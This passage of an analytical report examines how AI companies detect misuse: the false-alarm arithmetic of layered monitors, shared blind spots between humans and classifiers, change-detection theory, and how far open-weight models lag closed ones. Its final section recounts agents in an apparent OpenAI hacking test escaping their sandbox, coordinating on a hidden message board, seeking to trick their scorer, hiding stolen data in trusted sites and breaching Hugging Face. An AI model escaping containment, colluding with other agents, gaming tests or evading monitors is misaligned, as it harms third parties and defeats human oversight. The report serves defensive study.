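Even so, investigating these alarms might be worthwhile. Suppose that one dangerous conversation in 1,000 leads to a loss of $1 billion, so that stopping one is worth $1 million on average. An alarm with a one-in-11,000 chance of being true is worth about $90 to investigate, far more than three minutes of somebody's time should cost. A company could rationally read a million alarms to find about 90 threats, provided that its reviewers could still recognise a threat after thousands of false alarms and could stop it.

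### Whether a second check solves the problem

A more efficient way to reduce the false alarms is to pass every alarm to a second monitor. If the second monitor has the same recall and false-positive rate as the first, and its errors are independent of the first's, it keeps 81 of the 90 true alarms and about 1,000 of the million false ones. One in 13 of the remaining alarms is then true, and people could read them all in about 54 hours. However, the second monitor would dismiss nine threats that the first one caught.

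Independence is a strong assumption, because the harmless conversations that reach the second monitor are the ones that look most dangerous. A novelist working out how a character poisons a rival, or a toxicology student preparing for an exam, may set off any monitor that reads the same words. In Anthropic's system, the careful check still blocks about 5% of the harmless actions that the quick check flags. At that rate, about 50,000 of the million false alarms would remain after the second monitor, instead of 1,000.

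Shared errors also matter when a company uses a second monitor to catch threats the first one misses. Two monitors that each miss 10% of threats would together miss only 1% if their errors were independent, but still 10% if they missed the same threats.

An experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) can be used to test whether people and an automatic classifier tend to miss the same dangerous commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers to work with the coding agent and approve or reject its actions. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and let 116 through. The testers caught six of those 116, but would have been expected to catch about 16 if their misses had been unrelated to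 the classifier's. Chance would not easily explain the difference, which means that human approval would have added less to the classifier than the testers' overall record suggests.

Monitors often miss the same cases because they have the same information. Anthropic examined the actions that its classifier had wrongly allowed and found that the classifier had usually detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to the action. For instance, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. A second monitor reading the same request would face the same ambiguity, and if it was trained on similar data, it may make the same mistake.

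Adding a monitor that uses different evidence helps more. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't mislead it. A separate monitor that reads the agent's reasoning could detect a harmful intention behind actions that look innocent. The target of a cyberattack has a third kind of evidence in its login records, which don't depend on how the attacker phrased a request.

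It is also hard to measure how much a monitor misses. The first monitor overlooks ten threats in the billion conversations, so an auditor reading unflagged conversations at random would have to read about 100 million, on average, to find one. OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity that passes its first screening to further review, according to NDTV Profit. A sample of that size would contain, on average, 0.5 of the ten missed threats, and the reviewer would still have to recognise any threat in it.

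OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect and that monitors may miss misbehaviour. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that an earlier OpenAI monitor identified all the incidents that people had reported. This is encouraging, but it covers only incidents that people had already noticed, and unnoticed ones may be harder to detect. Published recall figures have a similar limitation because they mostly come from known or invented cases. A monitor that catches 90% of the threats testers thought of might catch a much smaller share of the threats they didn't.

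### Speed, sensitivity and human attention

If a company lowers the threshold at which a monitor raises an alarm, the monitor catches a larger share of real threats but also raises more false alarms. For threats that unfold over time, it also raises the alarm sooner.

Statisticians have studied this trade-off under the name "quickest change detection". *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) traces the theory to quality control in factories. An observer receives one measurement after another, and at an unknown moment the process producing them changes. The observer wants to detect the change as soon as possible without raising too many false alarms. *Minimum Delay Object Detection From Video* (2019) points out that if false alarms didn't matter, the best rule would be to sound the alarm at the first observation.

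A typical method keeps a running score. Each observation that fits the changed process better than the normal one raises the score, and the alarm goes off when the score passes a threshold. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey, gives an example in which the alarm comes 60 observations after the change. That delay is two months if observations are daily, or one second if there are 60 a second. A more sensitive setting would have shortened the delay but set off a false alarm at the 112th observation, long before the change.

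There is a limit to how far better statistics can reduce the delay. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) derives a lower bound that is approximately

delay ≥ (log T + log(1/δ)) / c

where the delay is a number of observations, T is the number of observations in the whole period, δ is the permitted probability of a false alarm, and c reflects how much evidence each observation adds. The logarithm makes a low false-alarm rate cheaper than one might fear. Suppose that each check, on average, doubles the odds that a threat is real. Ten doublings multiply the odds by 1,024, so a thousandfold cut in the probability of a false alarm requires about ten more checks.

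With a check every 30 minutes, however, ten more checks take five hours. That delay is acceptable for an intrusion that lasts for days but far too long for one that lasts an hour. Checking every three minutes would cut the delay to 30 minutes only if each check still brought as much new evidence, but an agent does much less in three minutes than in 30. The bound also assumes that the data follow one fixed pattern before the change and another after it, whereas an attacker can change behaviour at any time.

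Checks also cost money, but a company can make fewer of them without delaying the alarm much. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control* (2011) analyses a method with two thresholds. The observer skips observations while suspicion is below the lower threshold, resumes them above it, and sounds the alarm at the upper one. With a fixed budget for observations, the method's delay approaches that of the best method with no such budget as the permitted probability of a false alarm goes to zero. AI companies do something similar when they screen everything cheaply and investigate only what looks suspicious. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, describes cheap classifiers that read a model's internal activity as a practical part of the safeguards at leading companies.

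People are the slowest part of the process, and their attention is limited. Suppose a reviewer needs three minutes per alarm on average, and can therefore handle 20 an hour. If alarms arrive at random and some take longer to review than others, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time from an alarm to the end of its review as 1/(20 − a) hours, where a is the number of alarms per hour. This is six minutes at ten alarms an hour and 30 minutes at 18. At 20 or more, the backlog keeps growing. If confirmation took 30 minutes instead of 3 in the earlier timing example, the average total would rise from 53 minutes to 80, and most threats that take an hour to cause harm would succeed. Lowering the alarm threshold can therefore delay the response, even though each threat triggers an alarm sooner, because reviewers have more alarms to check. Reviewers can deal with the most serious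 alarms first, but only if the monitor can identify them.

Reviewers may also stop paying attention, which is known as alarm fatigue. In the experiment with paid testers, people rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's performance did not change with session length. In ordinary use, Anthropic found that people approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits. People may concentrate better on a few large decisions than on many small ones, or they may find more to object to in a plan.

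These results may not apply to security staff. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, while professional responders are trained and know that an alarm may be serious. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that its classifier does better than people. But if reviewers did only as well as the testers, they would confirm 11 of the 81 true alarms left after two independent stages.

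The team that built the malicious-command detector recommends accepting more false alarms and employing analysts to sort through them, because tuning the detector to raise fewer alarms risks missing real attacks. This is sensible if the analysts have enough time and stay attentive, but extra alarms can make tired or overloaded analysts catch fewer threats. The best threshold depends partly on how many alarms the analysts can handle, and on what happens to harmless users while alarms are reviewed. A company can tolerate many false alarms if each one makes an agent retry a command, but not if each one shuts down a hospital's computer system.

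Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, whereas better information can reduce both. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's classifier with invented cases of harmful behaviour, Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public or private. The classifier then missed 7% of attacks, down from 12%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the updated version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic did not report how the change affected harmless actions in this test.

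More information does not always help, though. In earlier tests, the classifier did worse when Anthropic also gave it the agent's explanations and command results. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when given only the commands, but then it blocked actions users had clearly requested.

### Threats spread over many conversations

So far, we have treated each conversation as either dangerous or harmless. But a harmful project may be spread over weeks of conversations, none of which would justify an alarm on its own. A monitor can detect such a project only by keeping records of earlier conversations and adding up the evidence.

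Bayes' rule shows how much a monitor can gain by remembering a user's earlier conversations. Suppose one account in ten million belongs to somebody planning an attack, and each day's conversation is one that a planner is three times as likely to have as an innocent user. After one conversation, the odds that the user is a planner are three in ten million, and they never rise above that for a monitor that assesses each conversation separately. If the monitor remembers earlier conversations, each further one multiplies the odds by three, provided it adds independent evidence. After 15 conversations, the odds have grown by a factor of 3^15, or about 14 million, and the probability is about 59%.

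In practice, evidence accumulates more slowly because a user's conversations aren't independent. A chemistry student asks about chemistry every day, and the fifteenth question adds little evidence to the first. The monitor has to judge whether a harmful project explains the questions as a group better than a course or a job does. False alarms are again a problem, because among millions of users, many will have innocent interests that happen to form a worrying pattern.

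A monitor that remembers past activity needs time to accumulate evidence. Fifteen days may be soon enough to interrupt a biological project that needs months in a laboratory, but it is too late for a cyberattack that is over in an hour, unless the preparations began much earlier.

Several people may also work on one project, or one person may use several accounts. Each account then contains only part of the evidence, and the company has to work out which accounts belong together. If it connects them wrongly, it may treat strangers as conspirators. It also has to keep records of many innocent people for weeks, which raises some of the objections to surveillance again, though on a smaller scale.

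AI agents need similar treatment. An agent on a long task can produce more text than fits into its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. A monitor that reads only the latest part may miss the context that makes an action dangerous. OpenAI's investigating agent can therefore review the available transcripts across several windows, according to NDTV Profit. No company can review conversations on a competitor's servers, so in a case like the attack on the Mexican agencies, neither company could have assembled the whole record without the other's help.

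## How dangerous abilities spread, and why they can go unrecognised

A company can combine evidence from suspicious conversations only if they take place on its own servers, and an attacker who downloads an open-weight model can run it elsewhere. Defenders therefore need to know how soon open-weight models catch up with the most capable hosted ones, and they need someone to discover a dangerous ability before that happens.

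### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that since January the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, by an average of four months. The average gap on this index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In an earlier edition of the comparison, Epoch AI had reported a gap of three months and about 7 points.

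The lag of a single model is less certain than the average suggests. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scores 153.5. But the uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159, which includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The estimated lag also depends on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. If Epoch's index had the same bias, the real lag would be closer to eight months. Private tests could instead overstate the gap, because the people who use them often rely on outside companies to run the open-weight models, and those companies may run them badly.

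For hacking alone, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in July 2026. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw. The tasks ranged from ones that needed only a technical background to ones that needed over ten years' experience in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

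AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a long attack without help. Its simulated company network has about 20 computers, and a complete attack takes 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best models at hacking even when it was released.

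These tests could overstate or understate what models can do. The simulated network had no defenders trying to stop the attack, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company. AISI also made no special effort to draw out the open-weight models' full ability, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. It warns against applying the result to other fields, so the lag in biology could be quite different.

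In AISI's tests of open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025, the lag was six to ten months, so it has narrowed, though not necessarily for good. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has measured, and no open-weight model had matched them by July. Kimi K3, another Moonshot model, beat GLM-5.2 in later tests by AISI and its American counterpart but was still well behind the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. On 16 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag on hacking at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. Half a year is a reasonable working figure for the hacking lag.

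### Why abilities become cheaper

A dangerous ability would spread even if nobody published a model's parameters, because training a model to a given standard keeps getting cheaper. Chips deliver more computation per dollar, and better algorithms need less computation. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) gives the example of an image classifier with 93% accuracy on a standard test, which cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

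Researchers distinguish two effects of the falling cost of training AI models. The "access effect" is that more people can afford to train a model with a given ability. The "performance effect" is that everyone gets a better model for the same money, including the companies that spend the most. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach a new ability first, and they can stay ahead while it spreads to others.

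Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and that the computation needed to train an image classifier halves every nine months. If both trends applied to a dangerous ability that first cost $100 million to train, the cost would fall to about $8 million after two years and about $600,000 after four. The rates may differ for language models, but the cost would still fall a long way within a few years.

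People usually don't have to wait for this, because a developer who publishes a model's parameters gives everyone its abilities at once. A leak does the same. Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company began giving it to researchers on request, according to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024).

Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. In October 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, published a test of more than 130 models on hundreds of requests that a terrorist might make. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five models failed, either by giving a complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject or by scoring below 90 out of 100. Open-weight and closed models had similar scores overall, but every model whose safeguards had been removed failed.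 One Meta model scored 97 with safeguards and about 3 without. Versions of popular models with the safeguards removed appear online within three days of release, so safeguards on open-weight models give defenders little extra time.

The test measured whether a model supplied what the researchers asked for, not whether anyone could have used the answer to carry out an attack. Apart from one extremist chatbot, the group found no evidence that terrorists were using these models. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CBS News that a model without safeguards isn't necessarily harmful, since refusals can also block useful work, such as his company's investigation of a hack against it.

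The performance effect gives defenders some hope, because the leading companies can use their better models for defence. This works less well where attacking is inherently easier than defending. Pilz and colleagues note that even an excellent model of proteins may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a slightly weaker one. The leaders' advantage also shrinks once a task has little room for improvement, because others keep catching up.

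### How an ability can exist before anyone knows of it

Developers have to test a language model after training to find out what it can do, because they don't program its abilities one by one. A model that passes a test has the ability, but one that fails may either lack it or have been given the wrong task or poor tools. Pilz and colleagues expect that some dangerous abilities will become apparent only once a model is widely available. For open-weight models, the discovery may come too late, because nobody can recall the parameters (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*).

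*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of how long such an ability can go unnoticed. The model places all AI abilities on a single scale of danger. The best AI system has a true level of danger, y, which rises as AI improves. Testers don't know y. They have tests for various levels, and their estimate of y is the highest level at which any test has succeeded. Tests for levels above y always fail, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

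Suppose AI becomes unacceptably dangerous at a threshold, y*. Testers notice that a system has crossed it when a test for some level between y* and y succeeds. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the probability that the testers have noticed is

P(noticed) = 1 − exp(−k(y − y*))

where k is the sensitivity of the tests. (If sensitivity varies from level to level, the total sensitivity between y* and y replaces k(y − y*).) The probability is zero at the moment of crossing. It rises as the system moves further beyond the threshold, because more of the tests for dangerous levels come within its reach. Even good testers will therefore usually notice late.

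In the paper's first illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and one set of tests is four times as sensitive as the other. Setting k to 2 and 0.5 reproduces the paper's results. Testers notice the crossing after an average of 0.5 units of progress with the more sensitive tests and about 1.5 units with the less sensitive ones. With the less sensitive tests, there is also an 8% chance that they still haven't noticed the crossing when the system reaches the top of the scale.

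Gaps in the tests are a bigger problem. If the testers have hardly any tests for levels above 6, so that k drops to 0.1 there, the chance of missing the crossing altogether rises to about 41% with the less sensitive tests and is about 9% with the more sensitive ones. If the threshold lies well inside the poorly tested range, the chance is over 80% with either kind of test.

Bova and colleagues measure the delay in units of AI progress. To compare it with the lag of open-weight models, suppose one unit takes four months. An open-weight model four months behind then reaches the threshold when the best closed model is one unit past it. The table gives the chance that testers have noticed the closed model's ability by then.

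| Lag of open-weight models | Sensitive tests | Less sensitive tests | Less sensitive tests, with hardly any above level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 86% | 39% | 39% |
| 7 months | 97% | 58% | 44% |
| 10 months | 99% | 71% | 48% |

If the tests were less sensitive and the lag were four months, an open-weight model would more often than not have the ability before anyone knew that any model had it. A longer lag helps much less if the testers have run out of suitable tests.

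The numbers are only illustrations, and Bova and colleagues say their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. Real abilities don't lie on one scale, since a model can be very good at hacking and poor at planning laboratory work. Nobody has worked out how sensitive real tests are in these terms, but the paper gives reasons to expect sensitivity to be lowest where it matters most. Competition leaves companies little time to develop tests for dangers that no model yet poses, and a model may deliberately do badly in a test. Staff close to a release date may dismiss a genuine warning as a false alarm.

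The paper recommends dividing the testing budget between the levels of ability that AI is about to reach and more dangerous ones. Testers' estimate falls further behind if they look only at the next level, but if they look only at the threshold, they don't see AI approaching it and may cut spending on tests because nothing seems to be happening.

### Why the same model can look weak or strong

A test result also depends on elicitation, which is how well the tester draws out what the model can do. Suppose a model completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks with standard software, and nearly all with software that helps it keep track of a long task. A tester who used only the standard software would badly underestimate the model's hacking ability.

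Tests can also be too easy to show how capable a model is. METR measures how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that a model succeeds at half the time. In May 2026 it put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. Such a test loses what Bova and colleagues call sensitivity at the top of its scale, so it can't clearly separate a model that can manage a few days' work from one that can manage several weeks'.

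Even a thorough test before release covers only the tools and data that the testers had. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to improve a finished model without retraining it from scratch: giving it more computation when it runs, building better software around it, and combining it with special data or equipment. A new method of using extra computation let one small open-weight model perform as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw. Earlier research found that specialised data can improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training computation would.

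Once somebody publishes the design of such software, anyone can copy it. A company can respond by restricting its hosted model, but nobody can restrict an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Goemans and colleagues argue that as ordinary models improve, more people will be able to reach a dangerous level of ability with them, even if the best results still need the best model. This is their reply to the objection that the underlying model still limits what people can achieve, and they accept that most of the well-known demonstrations used models at or near the frontier. They want developers to ask what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, and to retest released models whenever new methods appear.

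### Who can still watch open-weight models in use

Large open-weight models need powerful computers, which many users rent, so the companies that rent them out are an obvious place to look for misuse. Goemans and colleagues consider three kinds of check and find serious obstacles to each.

A computing company could verify its customers' identities, as banks do. This would help investigators after an incident, but critics consider a rule requiring this incompatible with privacy law, and the company would learn little from it about what its customers are doing.

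If the company runs the model for its customers, it could also use software to scan their requests and keep a record only when there are strong signs of misuse, such as work on a pathogen. Scanning is harder when customers rent machines and run the model themselves, because the company doesn't handle their requests. Confidential computing, which processes data in protected hardware that even the machine's owner can't read, might one day allow an automatic check without exposing the data to the company's staff. Without such a check, the same technology would hide misuse. Goemans and colleagues doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legally and commercially viable.

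A third option is to look for unusual patterns of computation without reading any text. An agent that searches a lot of code for flaws might use far more computation than an ordinary customer. But AISI's figures suggest many attacks would be too cheap to stand out. At advertised prices, a long run on its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the older Claude models.

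Goemans and colleagues think these checks would work best in combination. A sign of dangerous content together with a sudden rise in computation might justify looking at a few records, unless the customer was a verified user with a legitimate reason. They add that nobody has studied in depth whether this is feasible. Computing companies would also have to cooperate, because a customer rejected by one can go to another.

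None of this reaches people who run models on their own machines. Tech Against Terrorism ran a model without safeguards on a laptop, and the model produced answers about a biological toxin and explosives. The most capable open-weight models need more than a laptop, but a well-funded group could buy the hardware. Falling costs will make this easier, as Toner observes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. A task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

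Sites that distribute models can remove dangerous ones. Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 collections of files on Hugging Face that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards, and it wants public sites to prohibit models whose safeguards have been removed. In a July statement, Tech Against Terrorism (2026) said it wasn't asking for a ban on open models. Hugging Face says it moderates its site but considers some of the group's recommendations incompatible with open research. Removing a file may stop a casual user from finding it, but doesn't affect copies people already have. Licences are also a weak way to prevent misuse. According to Özcan and colleagues, Meta's models were allegedly put to Chinese military use although their licence forbids it.

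Investigators may be able to search a suspect's computer or demand a computing company's records, but these powers are of little use for real-time detection until something else has made the investigators suspicious. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), published by the British defence and security institute RUSI, argues that the UK should clarify how these powers apply before serious criminals use open-weight models routinely. RUSI notes that most documented criminal use of AI has so far involved closed models. This is only weak evidence that criminals prefer closed models, because the companies that run them look for misuse and publish what they find, while no company sees what happens when someone runs an open-weight model on a private machine.

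To monitor these risks itself, a government would need people from many fields and somewhere secure to keep the results. In 2024 NTIA, a US agency that advises on communications policy, wrote that effective monitoring would require technical, social, legal and economic expertise, and that agencies with knowledge of particular dangers might have to work together.

Suppliers of materials and the targets themselves can still detect some attacks whichever model the attacker used, so their role matters more as open-weight models improve. Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling laboratory equipment and checking DNA orders to stop people who already have dangerous knowledge.

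### Preparing before an ability spreads

Toner proposes using the adaptation buffer to make society harder to attack, because open-weight models are so difficult to monitor. She is responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous AI from spreading by tracking advanced chips, protecting model parameters from theft and strengthening safeguards.

Toner agrees with them that terrorists will probably attempt attacks with AI and that a single one could be catastrophic. But she objects that a state can control the most advanced AI at any moment much more easily than it can control AI of a fixed level of ability. Only a few organisations can afford to train the best model. But a model that can help a novice attack a power grid gets cheaper to build every year, so the authorities would have to watch more and more people with smaller and smaller computers. She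 compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium each year. Eventually the authorities would have to monitor anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner instead suggests training the operators of power grids and other essential services, building the newest AI into defensive software before attackers have anything comparable, and planning how the economy would recover from a major cyberattack. For biology, she suggests checks on DNA orders, treatments that work against many pathogens, stockpiles of protective equipment and better disease monitoring. She says she isn't an expert in either field and offers these only as examples. She also supports modest delays in openly releasing the most capable models, because delays lengthen the buffer.

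Bernardi and colleagues provide a more systematic way to choose such measures. They describe a chain in which someone develops an AI ability, the ability spreads, someone uses it, the use causes a first harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Controls on AI models act on the first two stages. Adaptation acts on the last three, through avoidance (making harmful use harder or less attractive), defence (stopping the use from causing the first harm) and remedy (limiting the damage that follows).

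In Bernardi and colleagues' example of a cyberattack on essential services, avoidance includes agreements to prosecute attackers across borders and better detection of intrusions. Defence includes AI tools that protect networks, and remedy includes spare capacity, quick repairs and compensation. They present adaptation as a complement to controls on AI, and argue that a well-adapted society could also allow more beneficial use and more open development.

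Both proposals therefore include detection in adaptation, and the other measures make detection easier. If the electricity company in the earlier example had kept a backup that the agent couldn't reach, it could have restored its servers, and a late alarm would have meant an interruption rather than lasting damage. Spare capacity and offline copies delay the harm, and they help even when nobody notices the attack. However, the measures compete for money, so a small water company may be able to afford a monitoring service or a set of spare controls, but not both.

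Defenders can prepare for a specific danger only once somebody knows about it or predicts it. If open-weight models reach an ability seven months after a closed model does, and testers take two months to notice it in the closed model, defenders have five months to prepare. If the lag is four months and testers need six, defenders have no time. A good forecast can add much more time than defenders have in either example, which is why Toner counts forecasting as a way to lengthen the buffer.

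Five months is enough to repair known software flaws or write an emergency plan, but is unlikely to be enough to change how thousands of organisations work. Suppose half of the operators that are still vulnerable complete an upgrade every six months. After five months, about 56% would still be vulnerable. If the forecast came a year earlier, operators would have 17 months, and about 14% would still be vulnerable at the end. Attackers could look for the remaining operators, so an upgrade that reaches most operators may not prevent the worst attack.

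The warning came earlier in biology. In 2025 Toner judged that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens. This was partly because OpenAI had said its models were close to being able to do so. Governments have therefore had more than a year to act on that danger, although nobody has shown how long open-weight models will take to match the best closed ones in biology.

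Toner acknowledges that her proposal has limits. If AI advances so quickly that several new threats arrive within a few years, together with economic and political upheaval, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." She also considers the possibility that someone finds a technique that suddenly makes existing open-weight models much better at hacking. Attackers would already have the models, so there would be no buffer, and defenders would have to rely on whatever protections were already in place.

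## Incidents in which AI agents acted before anyone noticed

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents got into computer systems their developers had not meant them to reach. Most of the agents ran on their developers' own servers, where detection should be easiest, but some incidents went unnoticed for days or months.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July is the best documented of these incidents. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to turn a software flaw into a working attack. Each agent had its own sandbox without direct internet access, but all of them could fetch software packages from a shared internal service called Artifactory, and they escaped through it. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

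The first signs came in the spring, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a missing file and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began to leave their own, which turned Artifactory into a message board. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, more than six weeks before the attack, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access.

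On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of Artifactory. The next day, a security tool raised an alarm about scanning on the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop. The agents continued until late on 4 July, when their traffic overloaded Artifactory and it stopped working.

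The following day, responders discovered that the agents had administrator control. They cancelled the agents' passwords, took the service offline and rebuilt it. OpenAI writes that the leaders of incident response still did not know about the message board, which responders had identified eight days earlier. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

An agent reached the public internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. By that afternoon the agents had also built a new message board. METR's report on the attack, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used the board, out of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. These counts are approximate because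 the data lack a small part of the agents' communication and the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

Many of the agents had a task that no OpenAI model had ever solved. ExploitGym has 198 such tasks out of 898, and they made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents were trying to pass a test, but explanations of their approach differ. OpenAI writes that they went looking for the solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it.

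On 10 July an agent found leaked passwords for 14 Hugging Face accounts and shared them on the board. At 04:38 on 11 July the agents obtained confidential settings from a Hugging Face server, including passwords for the company's internal systems. They ran their first command on one of the company's servers at 16:07. In less than 13 hours they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator access to several clusters (groups of linked servers). By 13 July they had also copied private source code.

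Hugging Face published its own timeline on 27 July. It covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, 44% of them on 11 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). The agents reached Hugging Face through a third party's server that they had taken over. Hugging Face dates the first commands on that server to 04:01 on 9 July and OpenAI dates them to 08:30, possibly because the companies counted different agents. Hugging Face's timeline starts more than a day after the agents first reached the internet, so anyone who relied on it alone would underestimate how long OpenAI had to stop them.

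### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real signals from the daily noise in its security records. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that the company discovered the intrusion by connecting several of these signals. According to noze, several security systems produced signals during the attack, but none of the alerts received a high enough priority, so the company did not understand the full attack while it was in progress. Hugging Face later wrote that its staff had to connect "thousands of low-signal events across several systems", as quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*.

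The agents' methods also made them hard to detect. They encoded stolen data and passed it, along with commands, through well-known public websites, which security tools tend to trust. A simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators found after working out the encoding. An alarm triggered by damage would not have helped much. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was behaving somewhat cautiously.

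Hugging Face's security team cut off network access on 13 July, and the last recorded action came at 14:14, nearly 58 hours after the first server's settings were exposed. The break-in began on a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response. All three of OpenAI's alarms, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, also came on weekends, though that may be a coincidence.

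The attack was already shrinking when Hugging Face cut it off, so the defenders may not have been solely responsible for ending it. The number of actions in Hugging Face's timeline fell from 7,677 on 11 July to 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of two batches of agents stopped running early on 12 July, and they don't know why.

### How OpenAI found out

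When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, it did not know whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI read the disclosure and contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about the safety of its own data.

At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alarm about unusual account activity connected with Artifactory. The agents responsible were by then attacking OpenAI's own systems, in a separate episode that did not contribute to the Hugging Face attack. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alarm. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including the security tool's own passwords. They also took full control of a server and created a new administrator account.

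On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face passwords among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the passwords and learned that it had already cancelled two of them because of the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes the same events, based on a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference. It agrees with the technical report on the main events, but both rely on information from OpenAI.

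OpenAI therefore recognised its role 12 days after its agents reached the internet and four days after the victim went public. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone, this alarm would not have gone off. Hugging Face might still have worked out where the attack came from, because it had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its investigation.

Finding every copy of the models involved took even longer. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with that family of research models, but later found one more version and shut it down on 29 July.

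### Why nobody was watching the agents' behaviour

OpenAI switched off the classifiers that would normally block dangerous requests so that it could measure how well its models could hack. It also had monitors for the models' written reasoning, but it had used them mainly on internal coding work and not on research runs like these. OpenAI relied on the sandbox to contain anything that went wrong. Ordinary security tools raised the alarms in June and July, but they monitored network traffic and accounts, and could not show what the agents were trying to do.

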